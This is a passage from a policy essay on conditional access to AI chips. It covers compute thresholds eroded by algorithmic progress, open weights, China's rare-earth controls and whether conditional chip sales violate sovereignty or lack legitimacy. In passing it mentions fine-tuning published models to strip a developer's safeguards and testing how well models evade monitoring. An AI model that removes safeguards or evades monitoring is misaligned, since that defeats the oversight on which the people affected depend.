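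Instead of using 20,000 chips to train its own model, Arvania's company could download a Chinese one and train it further on Arvanian text, which might take a few hundred chips. It would still need many more to serve millions of users, so open weights reduce such a country's need for American models much more than its need for American chips.

A downloaded model is also safer from foreign politics. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, customers abroad lost them at once. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can recall weights that are already on an Arvanian server. But Moonshot can stop publishing new weights, which would leave Arvania with a model that falls further behind every month.

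Open weights are a particular problem for a safety standard. If the coalition sold chips only to developers that test their models before release, a company could avoid the test by adapting someone else's published model on a small cluster, and could remove the original developer's safeguards in the same way. The coalition could still make rules for the large data centres that serve a published model to the public, but it would have little control over private users.

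### When a threshold stops working

Algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to train models, lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. This gradually weakens export rules and safety laws, because they often set thresholds at fixed amounts of computing.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in many cases considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. As one commenter there points out, Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" of the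 models.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, so if the rule were in force, the company could send their weights anywhere without a licence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point about domestic regulation. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

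A tenfold cut would not last long. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests of AI models into one scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then estimated how quickly the computing needed for a given score was falling, and arrived at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C operations now, then after t years it takes

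C ÷ 6<sup>t</sup>

At that rate the requirement falls tenfold in a little over 15 months, so a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> in early 2028 would catch roughly the same capabilities as one of 10<sup>26</sup> today.

The November 2026 rule sets its threshold by the size of a cluster, about 760 H100s, rather than the size of a training run. The table shows how long such a cluster, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would take to train a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today.

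| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10.5 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 21 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 18 days |

A cluster that is too small for this purpose in 2026 could be large enough by the end of 2028. BIS could lower the threshold every year, but a threshold of 76 H100s, or ten servers, would cover a great many ordinary businesses.

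The rate is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates it at 16 to 60 times a year, based on the models that used the least computing to reach each level. An older estimate was threefold a year. At threefold, a tenfold fall in the computing needed takes 25 months, and at sixtyfold it takes less than seven. A LessWrong commenter on the paper objected that the high figures depend mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have wasted computing. Later models could easily beat them, so doing so is weak evidence of progress among well-designed models. Sixfold seems a reasonable middle value, but it predates a change in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that since early that year OpenAI's models had been getting better at predicting text about seven times faster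 than before. Their other capabilities did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about why.

Anthropic suggests judging models by what they can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they contribute to building new AI, with outside evaluators inside the laboratories. This would be a better test than computing power, but harder to make a condition of a chip sale. A supplier can count the chips in a shipment, but to judge a model's capabilities, the coalition would need foreign developers to let its evaluators in.

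### Why large numbers of chips still matter

Leading companies have not reduced their spending on computing as their training methods improved. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $140 million, less than 2 per cent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest presumably goes on serving customers and on the many experiments that produce better methods.

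Small clusters may also benefit less from the new methods than the table assumes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In Davidson's invented example, a method makes a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations 1.1 times more efficient but a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations four times more efficient. Whoever has the most chips gains the most from such a method, even if everyone learns of it.

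The controls therefore have the most power over a country that wants to compete at the frontier or offer AI to its whole population, because either aim takes very many chips. They have much less power over a country that will accept models a year or two behind the leaders. This is a problem for safety, because a model does not become less dangerous when better ones appear. If a frontier model can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, a much smaller cluster may be enough to train one that can do the same in 2028. Chip controls would delay that, and a safety standard would need to provide for improving defences in that time.

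### China's controls on rare earths

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of the metals. In October it added five more and, for the first time, claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

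That claim resembles the US de minimis rule but reaches much further. A foreign product would have needed a Chinese licence if listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, compared with the usual US threshold of 25 per cent. A German machine worth $100,000 could have come under Chinese law because it contained $100 worth of magnets. China also planned to review case by case any exports for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. A Taiwanese factory could then have needed US permission to sell a chip and Chinese permission for the materials used to make it.

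These rules have never taken full effect. China suspended them for a year in November 2025 after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and the United States in turn suspended a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. China's April 2025 licence requirements remain in force. China has also suspended until 27 January a separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though it still forbids sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

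China has used the October controls mainly as a bargaining tool against the United States. The controls set no standard for AI and do not help a third country get chips, but they made Washington pause one of its own export controls, which no complaint from Malaysia or Poland has done as quickly. The same leverage makes it risky to threaten China's trade to slow its AI development. If China revived the controls, it could also use them against countries that depend on its metals and side too closely with the coalition.

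### A rival organisation in Shanghai

China also offers other countries a place to discuss rules. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, warning that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. A year later, governments agreed to establish it in Shanghai. The proposal emphasises shared standards and help for developing countries, which have had little say in American export rules.

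The organisation is a weak rival regulator, at least for now. The original proposal included no inspections or penalties, and China has too few spare chips to offer them widely as a reward for compliance. It could offer open models, training for officials and help with building data centres, which many governments would welcome. A government could accept this help while following American licence terms, since the chip rules do not bar it from attending the organisation's meetings in Shanghai. Over time the organisation might agree on technical standards that its members write into their own laws. These would compete with the coalition's requirements, especially if they were cheaper to meet.

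### Moonshot's missing training data

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that AI could make hacking easier. In Moonshot's own test, the model scored 81 per cent at finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the restriction. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

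No American access condition required this, and US rules try to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies like Moonshot. So safety practices can spread to companies outside the coalition without a promise of chips. Moonshot may have worried about its reputation, foreign customers, or attacks on China itself. It may also have expected Chinese regulation. About a week before the release, China proposed to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws automatically. The proposal probably came too late to cause the change, because Moonshot must have chosen its training data earlier, but the company could have known what officials were planning.

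The result was modest. The previous Kimi model had scored only 33 per cent, so Moonshot still published a much more capable hacking tool, and users with the right data can train some of the missing skills back in. Moonshot also chose the test, ran it and decided what score was acceptable. There is no outside inspector and no penalty, so other developers can ignore its example, and Moonshot can leave the material in next time if a competitor's model sells better.

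## Does conditional access violate another country's sovereignty?

Sovereignty is a state's right to govern its own territory without taking orders from other states. Both rivals and allies of the United States appeal to it against American export controls. China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Nine days later the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act, as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. The complaint amounts to an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

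1. A state may set its own rules for AI free of coercion by other states.
2. Denying a state chips unless it adopts certain rules is coercion.
3. So denying it chips on those terms wrongs it.

A state that gives in to coercion still passes its own laws, so Amodei's assurance that every nation would keep full authority over its own affairs does not settle whether conditional access violates sovereignty.

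### What a state is free to decide

The first premise has good support in law. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, a 1986 judgment about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that each state may freely choose its political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. It added that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one. A government that may decide its own level of armaments can presumably also decide whether AI developers need a licence.

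This freedom has limits. A state can give up part of it by treaty, and the court saw no obstacle to a binding promise even about domestic elections. A state must also respect the rights of other states, which matters for AI because a model released in one country can do damage in another. The premise also rules out only coercion, not other influence. Governments often change their laws to attract investors or qualify for loans, and few people think such incentives violate their sovereignty. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether withholding chips is coercion.

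### Threats, offers and baselines

Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* traces much of the modern debate to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. On the usual view, threats coerce people and offers do not. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Telling them apart requires a baseline, the situation that would exist without the proposal.

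Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises not to beat him the next day if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick thought that when these two baselines conflict, the one the recipient prefers should decide, so the slave faces a threat.

Alan Wertheimer, a political philosopher, instead based the comparison on what the recipient has a right to. *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett 2018) adapts two of his cases. In one, a private pharmacist sells urgently needed medicine for a reasonable $50. In the other, a public pharmacist who must provide the medicine free demands $50 for it. Both customers must pay to get the medicine, but only the public pharmacist coerces, because that customer already had a right to it for free.

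Suppose the coalition tells two countries that they can buy chips only if they create a regulator to test large AI models before release. Arvania, the hypothetical country without a chip industry, has never been able to buy advanced chips. Its neighbour Corland bought 20,000 of them three years ago without this condition, built data centres for them, and now needs newer ones to keep its customers.

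If the baseline is what each country could normally expect, Arvania receives an offer and Corland a threat. Nozick drew the same distinction with a drug dealer. If an addict's regular dealer suddenly refuses to sell unless the addict beats someone up, the dealer is making a threat, but a stranger who proposes the same exchange is making an offer.

But an expectation of future sales does not always give the buyer grounds for complaint. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's point that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt thought the case changes when the customer depends on the merchant. Corland depends on the coalition, but that alone does not show what the coalition owes it.

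Wertheimer's test gives a more useful answer. Arvania has no right to the chips, so the coalition may refuse to sell them. Buying chips three years ago doesn't give Corland a right to next year's, but it does have a right to use the chips it owns and to receive what suppliers have promised by contract or treaty. If the coalition disabled Corland's chips or broke those promises to get the regulator, that would be a threat. If coalition governments had encouraged Corland to build the data centres, they would also owe it fair notice and time to adjust, but not a permanent supply of chips.

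The November 2026 rule resembles Corland's case more than Arvania's. A Malaysian operator that bought chips when renting them to Chinese companies seemed lawful now needs a licence for large rentals. The 90-day period for existing customers gives operators some time to adjust, but not much for a business that relies on multi-year contracts. The rule applies the licence requirement to companies and does not directly order Malaysia to change its law.

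It also matters whether the coalition blocks other sellers. The philosopher David Zimmerman argues that an offer can coerce if the person making it keeps the recipient from something better. Kiener's example is someone who offers a worker a badly paid job while preventing that worker from finding another. A country that only declines to sell its own chips does nothing like this, but one that also forces other suppliers to refuse comes much closer. BIS made one of Arvania's alternatives riskier when it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law.

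Unequal power isn't enough to show coercion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* points out in discussing rich and poor countries. What the stronger side demands also matters. Some philosophers think it is wrong to tie a permissible act to an improper demand, as a blackmailer does by offering to keep quiet about a crime in return for money. A demand to test models is closely related to the chips that train them. In an article for the think tank ORF America, Raj Shekhar objects to the Diffusion Rule's limits on about 150 countries but suggests making American support conditional on cooperation over AI safety. Trump's demand that Brazil stop prosecuting a former president would be much harder to defend as a condition for chips.

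The argument may also use "coercion" in two senses. According to Kiener, some philosophers define it without moral judgement. By that definition, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman, even though the officer has every right to do so. The coalition may well be coercing Malaysia in this sense, since its prime minister saw "no other choice", but it does not follow that the coalition wrongs Malaysia. In Wertheimer's sense, coercion is normally wrong, but critics must first show that the coalition threatens to do something it has no right to do before they can call the threat coercion.

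Even rightful pressure can be bad for those who live under it, so a customer with no right to a foreign model may still have good reason to avoid depending on it. Garnett gives the example of someone who threatens to end a relationship unless their partner leaves a religious community. The partner has no right to the relationship, but still has to live by another person's will. Allies were in a similar position when the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that businesses abroad lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. They add that the French president said European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. They compare this dependence to satellite navigation, where the mere possibility of the United States denying access to GPS led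 Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo.

### The Nicaragua judgment

International law forbids one state to intervene in another's affairs by coercion. The United States stopped economic aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent, and banned all trade with the country on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua argued that these measures together violated the principle of non-intervention. The International Court of Justice held that the United States had clearly breached the principle by training and supplying the rebels, but said it was "unable to regard" the economic measures as a breach.

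The ICJ also held that a state may stop trading with another when it sees fit, unless a treaty or some other legal obligation prevents it. In this case, the two countries had guaranteed freedom of commerce in a 1956 treaty of friendship, which either could end with a year's notice. The United States gave notice on the same day that it imposed the embargo. The court decided by 12 votes to 3 that the embargo broke the treaty.

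American security interests did not excuse the embargo. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the judges held that the United States could not decide for itself what was necessary. They found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies, which Washington had criticised for four years, had become a threat to those interests in May 1985.

A refusal to sell AI chips is much milder than a ban on all trade, so it is unlikely to be unlawful intervention under this judgment. Adding a condition probably would not change that, because the United States had also openly wanted Nicaragua to change its policies. But the judges gave almost no reasons and limited their ruling to the measures before them. They also relied on a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration that forbids economic measures "to coerce another State" into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights.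 A country whose hospitals and banks all ran on foreign AI could argue that cutting off that AI was far more coercive than reducing a sugar quota. Until a court accepts that argument, such a country would be safer getting a supply treaty before it builds its services on foreign AI.

### The Siberian pipeline

A state may stop its own exports, but that does not settle whether it may stop another state's. States normally make laws for their own territory and nationals. They sometimes claim authority over foreign conduct that harms them or threatens their security, but other states often dispute how far that authority extends. The limits on enforcement are stricter. For example, American officials may not search a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's permission.

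The most important dispute over export controls of this kind began after Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. The Reagan administration blamed the Soviet Union and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to it. Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 the United States extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. A British factory that made turbines under an American licence could therefore break American law by delivering them to the Soviet Union.

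The European Community replied in August that the measures were unacceptable under international law. It argued that goods and technology "do not have any nationality", so the use of American know-how in a European factory gave the United States no authority over it. France ordered the French subsidiary of the Texan company Dresser to deliver its compressors, and Britain forbade several companies to comply with the American ban. The United States responded by cutting off American exports to companies that broke the ban.

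A Dutch court also rejected the American claim. Sensor, an American-owned company in the Netherlands, had refused to deliver measuring equipment to a French buyer because the equipment was going to the Soviet Union. The court ordered delivery. It found that Sensor was a Dutch company, that American foreign policy interests did not justify control over it, and that the sale would not have the kind of direct effect inside the United States that might do so. President Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982, after talks with allies on trade with the Soviet bloc.

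The episode did not settle the law, because the United States gave way without conceding the legal point and the Dutch ruling bound only the parties. Through the foreign direct product rule, the United States now makes a similar claim over chips made abroad with American technology, and governments have not always resisted it as Europe did then. Taiwan's government, for example, did not order TSMC to keep supplying Huawei in 2020. Customary law develops from what states do and accept as lawful, so years of tolerance could strengthen the American position. But companies might comply only because they need American supplies, which would not show that their governments accept the rule as lawful.

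The MATCH Act has revived the European objection. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in April 2026 (Chen, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, 2026). Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called it "extra-jurisdictional" (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026) and announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner said controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026).

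The Dutch case is strong for a machine built in the Netherlands and serviced by Dutch staff. It is weaker if the machine contains controlled American parts, because the United States could have refused to supply them or attached conditions to their sale. China's complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction" is also weakened by its own suspended rare-earth rules, which make a similar claim over foreign goods.

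### Export restrictions under the GATT

Most countries in this dispute are bound by the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main agreement on goods. Article XI forbids members to ban or restrict exports through quotas, licences or other measures, though they may tax exports. Under Article I, a member that gives one country an advantage, including in its export rules, must give the same advantage to all members. Requiring a licence for exports to Malaysia but not to Germany seems to conflict with both articles.

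In 1988, after a complaint by the European Community, a GATT panel found that Japan's pressure on its companies restricted chip exports in breach of Article XI. Japan had agreed with the United States to stop the companies from selling chips too cheaply, and it monitored their prices in other countries as well. Japan did not invoke national security in its defense.

In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American security controls on exports discriminated against it, and the GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, finds that governments and panels have never properly explained how such controls fit with the treaty's main duties. Jaffe considers it a "surprisingly close call" whether the American chip controls breach Articles I and XI and whether the security exception would excuse them.

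That exception, Article XXI, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The 1956 treaty in the Nicaragua case lacked the words "it considers", and the ICJ relied on that difference. But the GATT exception covers only certain situations, two of which could apply to chips: trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations".

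For decades the United States has maintained that only the member can judge whether the exception applies. A panel rejected this in 2019, in a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian goods passing through Russia, and ruled that panels can decide whether an emergency exists. If one does, the member has wide freedom to define its security interests, provided it acts in good faith and its measures have some plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly become an emergency. In 2022, panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs because a worldwide surplus of metal was not this kind of emergency.

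Under these rulings, the United States might have trouble proving an emergency with China, because the two governments have been negotiating trade truces and BIS now licenses sales of some powerful chips to Chinese customers. It would have a better case under the military clause, since armies use AI chips and can get them through civilian buyers. But no panel has settled how far that clause covers chips with both civilian and military uses. The argument also weakens as the link to an army becomes less direct, for example when BIS restricts a Malaysian operator because its tenant is a Chinese shopping company.

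China filed a complaint about the chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. It argued, among other things, that exporters in other countries may have to follow 29 steps to comply, and that the United States "compels other WTO Members to follow suit". According to Jaffe, China revised or extended the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but no panel has heard it. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the dispute as pending. Even a Chinese victory might change little. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so the losing side can block a ruling by appealing it, as the United States did over steel.

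### Shrimp, turtles and foreign policies

The closest trade case to a safety condition for chips is a dispute over US restrictions on shrimp imports. Shrimp nets drown sea turtles, so the United States required its own trawlers to fit a device that lets turtles escape. Under a 1989 law, it also banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting turtles adequately. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained that the United States was using access to its market to dictate their fishing laws.

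In 1998 the Appellate Body refused to rule out such conditions in principle. Article XX of the GATT allows measures for certain aims, including conserving natural resources and protecting human life and health. The Appellate Body reasoned that these exceptions would mean little if a member could never make trade depend on another country's policies. It also found that the United States had a sufficient connection to the turtles because they migrated through American waters.

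The United States still lost because of how it applied the law. It required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, whatever the conditions in their waters. It gave some countries three years to adapt and others only four months. It had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained, and it gave countries that applied for certification no proper hearing.

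The United States then changed its guidelines to accept programmes "comparable in effectiveness" to its own. It also offered to negotiate a turtle agreement in the Indian Ocean region. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to make a serious effort to reach an agreement but did not have to succeed before enforcing its law.

The shrimp rulings concerned imports, but Article XX applies to export restrictions too. A coalition could therefore argue that testing whether models can help with biological weapons protects human life. It would have to show that the condition was necessary and that no less restrictive measure would provide the same protection. To avoid the faults of the 1998 case, it should accept other tests that work equally well, give countries similar time to comply, and negotiate before imposing the condition. A testing requirement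 that applied only to foreign developers would also be hard to defend, since even the shrimp law applied to American trawlers.

### The coalition's replies

The coalition can reply that no state has a right to another's exports, and the Nicaragua judgment largely supports this. The argument is weaker between WTO members, which have promised not to restrict exports without an accepted reason. It also does not justify controls on other countries' products. The United States has no duty to supply Arvania with American chips, but that does not give it the right to forbid a Korean company from selling Korean chips there.

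The other main reply is that AI can harm people across borders, and international law already limits what a state may allow on its territory. From the 1920s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged crops and forests in Washington state. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another, and it ordered controls on the smelter. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ stated a more general duty that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors, and the court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning.

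The duty to prevent serious harm abroad is mainly a duty to take reasonable care. A government with a dangerous laboratory on its territory must try to prevent such harm, but it does not have to guarantee that none will occur. Applying the duty to AI seems reasonable when a government knows that a company is about to release a model that can help people make biological weapons. It is less clear that the duty covers a model that poses only a possible future risk, and no international court has applied it to AI. If the duty applies, it also binds the United States, where companies develop many of the most capable models.

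A breach would not entitle other states to intervene in the offending state's territory. After the explosions at Corfu, the British navy swept the Albanian channel for mines without permission, partly to collect evidence. The ICJ held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had failed in its duty. The judges warned that a right to intervene in this way "would be reserved for the most powerful States".

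Refusing to sell chips requires no action on foreign territory, unlike sweeping another country's waters. Remotely disabling chips in a data centre that Corland owns is closer to sweeping, unless Corland agreed to that possibility when it bought the chips. The argument from harm therefore supports withholding new chips more easily than interfering with chips already sold.

This argument also supports only the conditions that reduce the harm. A requirement to test models before release would address the danger directly. The security standards now in force deal only with who gets the technology, so a government cannot justify them by citing the dangers of AI in general.

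### What survives of the objection

| Measure | Moral complaint | Legal complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain denial | Weak, unless the supplier promised to sell or blocks other sellers | Possible under the GATT, subject to the security exception; stronger if another treaty guarantees trade |
| Access condition on a first sale | Weak if the demand concerns risks from the chips or the models they train | Possible under the GATT, especially if the terms are rigid or discriminatory |
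| New condition on chips already sold or promised | Strong if the buyer had good reason to rely on the old terms | Depends on contracts, treaties and any action on foreign territory |
| Control of foreign-made goods | Strong if the government where they are made has not agreed | Strong, but unsettled since 1982 |

The claim that conditional access violates sovereignty is too broad. The coalition does not wrong Arvania by offering it chips on sensible terms, even if Arvania would prefer no terms at all. Corland has a much better complaint if the coalition uses Corland's existing data centres to force it to accept new rules.

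When the United States restricts exports of foreign-made goods, the exporting country's government usually has the first complaint. If Washington stops a Dutch machine from leaving the Netherlands, it overrides a decision that belongs to the Dutch government, and the intended buyer loses a willing seller. If the Dutch government freely agrees, most of the legal objection disappears, because the Netherlands is entitled to refuse to export its own goods. But the buyer still cannot get the machine and has no other supplier.

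## What would make the coalition's rules legitimate to those outside it?

Even if an access condition breaks no treaty and coerces nobody, outsiders can still ask what gives the coalition the right to set it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule. Ruling means making rules and getting people to follow them by rewarding compliance or penalising breaches, as the coalition does through access conditions. People under a legitimate institution also have a reason to comply that does not depend on the merits of each rule. For example, someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has a reason to follow even one they think is silly.

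### Legality, effectiveness and acceptance

A lawful rule is not always legitimate. Congress gave BIS its authority over exports, but Malaysians do not elect Congress. Treaties do not automatically make rules legitimate either. A common view is that an international institution is legitimate if states lawfully agreed to create it, but Buchanan and Keohane object that many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on.

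Neither effectiveness nor acceptance shows that the coalition has a right to rule. A criminal gang can effectively control a port and punish everyone who defies it without having any right to do so. Governments may accept rules out of fear or self-interest. Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the November 2026 rule, but The Straits Times reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had concerns about it. Even a public that sincerely believes in an institution's authority can be mistaken.

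Beliefs about legitimacy still have practical effects. A country that complies only to keep access to the coalition's chips has no reason to continue once Chinese chips are good enough. Buchanan and Keohane think support based on moral reasons is more stable, because it can survive a change in interests. They also think an institution can be legitimate without being fully just, because people disagree about what justice demands, and progress towards it needs working institutions, which will be imperfect.

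A supplier can refuse a sale without having any right to rule the buyer, but it needs that right if its terms govern for years what buyers do with chips they own, or if they cover chips made in other countries.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, whose major actions need the consent of states. An American agency acting alone is a different kind of body, but it has at least as much to justify because no other members can restrain it.

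On one view, an institution is presumed illegitimate unless democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. Not every such state has to agree, since a democracy fighting an unjust war should not have a veto over the body that tries to stop it. Consent also counts for less when refusing would do a state serious harm. A weak democracy would suffer badly outside the World Trade Organization, so its membership is barely voluntary. Brazil, a democracy, did not agree to the November rule. If it now signed an agreement to get off the list, that would be weak evidence of consent.

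The coalition does better on what Buchanan and Keohane call minimal moral acceptability. This standard requires that an institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence. Refusing to sell AI chips rarely violates these rights, though suddenly cutting off a model that hospitals rely on might. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources to help. So even if more chips would improve Arvania's hospitals, that alone would not show that the coalition is illegitimate.

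Comparative benefit is harder to show. An institution should provide benefits that people could not get without it, and its claim to legitimacy is weaker if a feasible alternative would provide far more. The security standards now in force mainly protect an American lead over China. Some Malaysians may think this makes their region safer, but many would disagree. The coalition has not adopted a safety standard, which would give it its best argument from benefit because a dangerous pathogen designed with an untested model could reach Malaysia too.

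An institution has integrity if its conduct broadly matches its stated aims and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the IMF in the 1990s went easier on borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. The American controls raise a similar suspicion. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its review of some chip sales to China itself, and ten months later it required licences for Malaysian companies that have no Chinese customers. Officials can reply that the sales to China also need licences and involve weaker chips. The exemption for American-owned companies is harder to reconcile with the aim of stopping diversion, unless those companies carry less risk.

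The standard also requires accountability. Someone must be able to judge an institution's conduct against known criteria, get the information needed to do so, and penalize the institution if it fails. Most global institutions are accountable to somebody, but often to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally answered more to its largest donors than to the people its projects affect. BIS answers to the president and Congress, neither of which is accountable to Malaysians.

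Even Americans may find it hard to tell who is responsible for the November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written it and directed its release. Foreign companies and governments can comment on it only now that it is in force. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites a section of the 2018 export control act that lets officials change rules without prior notice and comment. The same section exempts their decisions from the statute that people ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court.

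Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting notice-and-comment procedures for global institutions. Outsiders can tell whether an institution answers questions, even though they often cannot judge whether it is effective or fair. If it persistently withholds information they need, they may presume that it is illegitimate, just as a buyer should distrust a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect a used car. On the day the rule took effect, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance and more support for companies. If BIS answers such questions promptly, it will weaken the presumption that its rules are illegitimate.

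### A say for those affected

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This all-affected principle would give Malaysian operators, and perhaps their customers, a claim to influence American chip rules. It would also give the coalition's citizens a claim to influence Arvania's AI law, because a model released in Arvania could help someone attack people in Canada or Japan.

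Almost every decision affects almost everyone a little. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that nobody can know whom a decision will affect before knowing what the options are, so the principle that everyone affected should have a say seems to require giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* argues that affected interests do not justify global democracy, because countries do not yet depend on one another enough.

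A narrower principle avoids much of this difficulty by giving a say only to those whom a rule binds. A Malaysian operator must ask permission before renting its own chips to certain tenants, while a patient whose hospital uses the operator's data centre has no new duties. A say can be less than an equal vote, such as a right to comment or a seat on a committee. Under this principle, operators and their governments have a strong claim to a say, but it leaves out people who suffer the effects of a rule without having to obey it.

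### Legitimacy by results

Good results can also help justify authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. Arvania already has a reason to stop its companies from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons. If the coalition's experts recognise such models more reliably than Arvanian officials do, Arvania serves its own aims by accepting their test.

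This argument gives less support to the November rule. Thailand has its own reasons to prosecute fraud, but limiting Chinese companies' access to computing power is mainly an American aim. The rule may therefore achieve exactly what Washington wants without giving Thailand a reason to regard it as legitimate.

A coalition that justifies itself by its results has an incentive to exaggerate them. It could credit its rules for every disaster that did not happen, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. Even real benefits may not justify imposing rules on countries that have not consented, just as a doctor who treats competent patients against their will wrongs them even if they recover. The coalition could address the risk of exaggeration by letting independent evaluators publish how well its tests work. It could partly address the lack of consent by accepting any other test that a country shows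 to be equally good. These remedies rely on openness and choice, which suggests that good results alone are not enough to make the rules legitimate.

### Power at someone else's discretion

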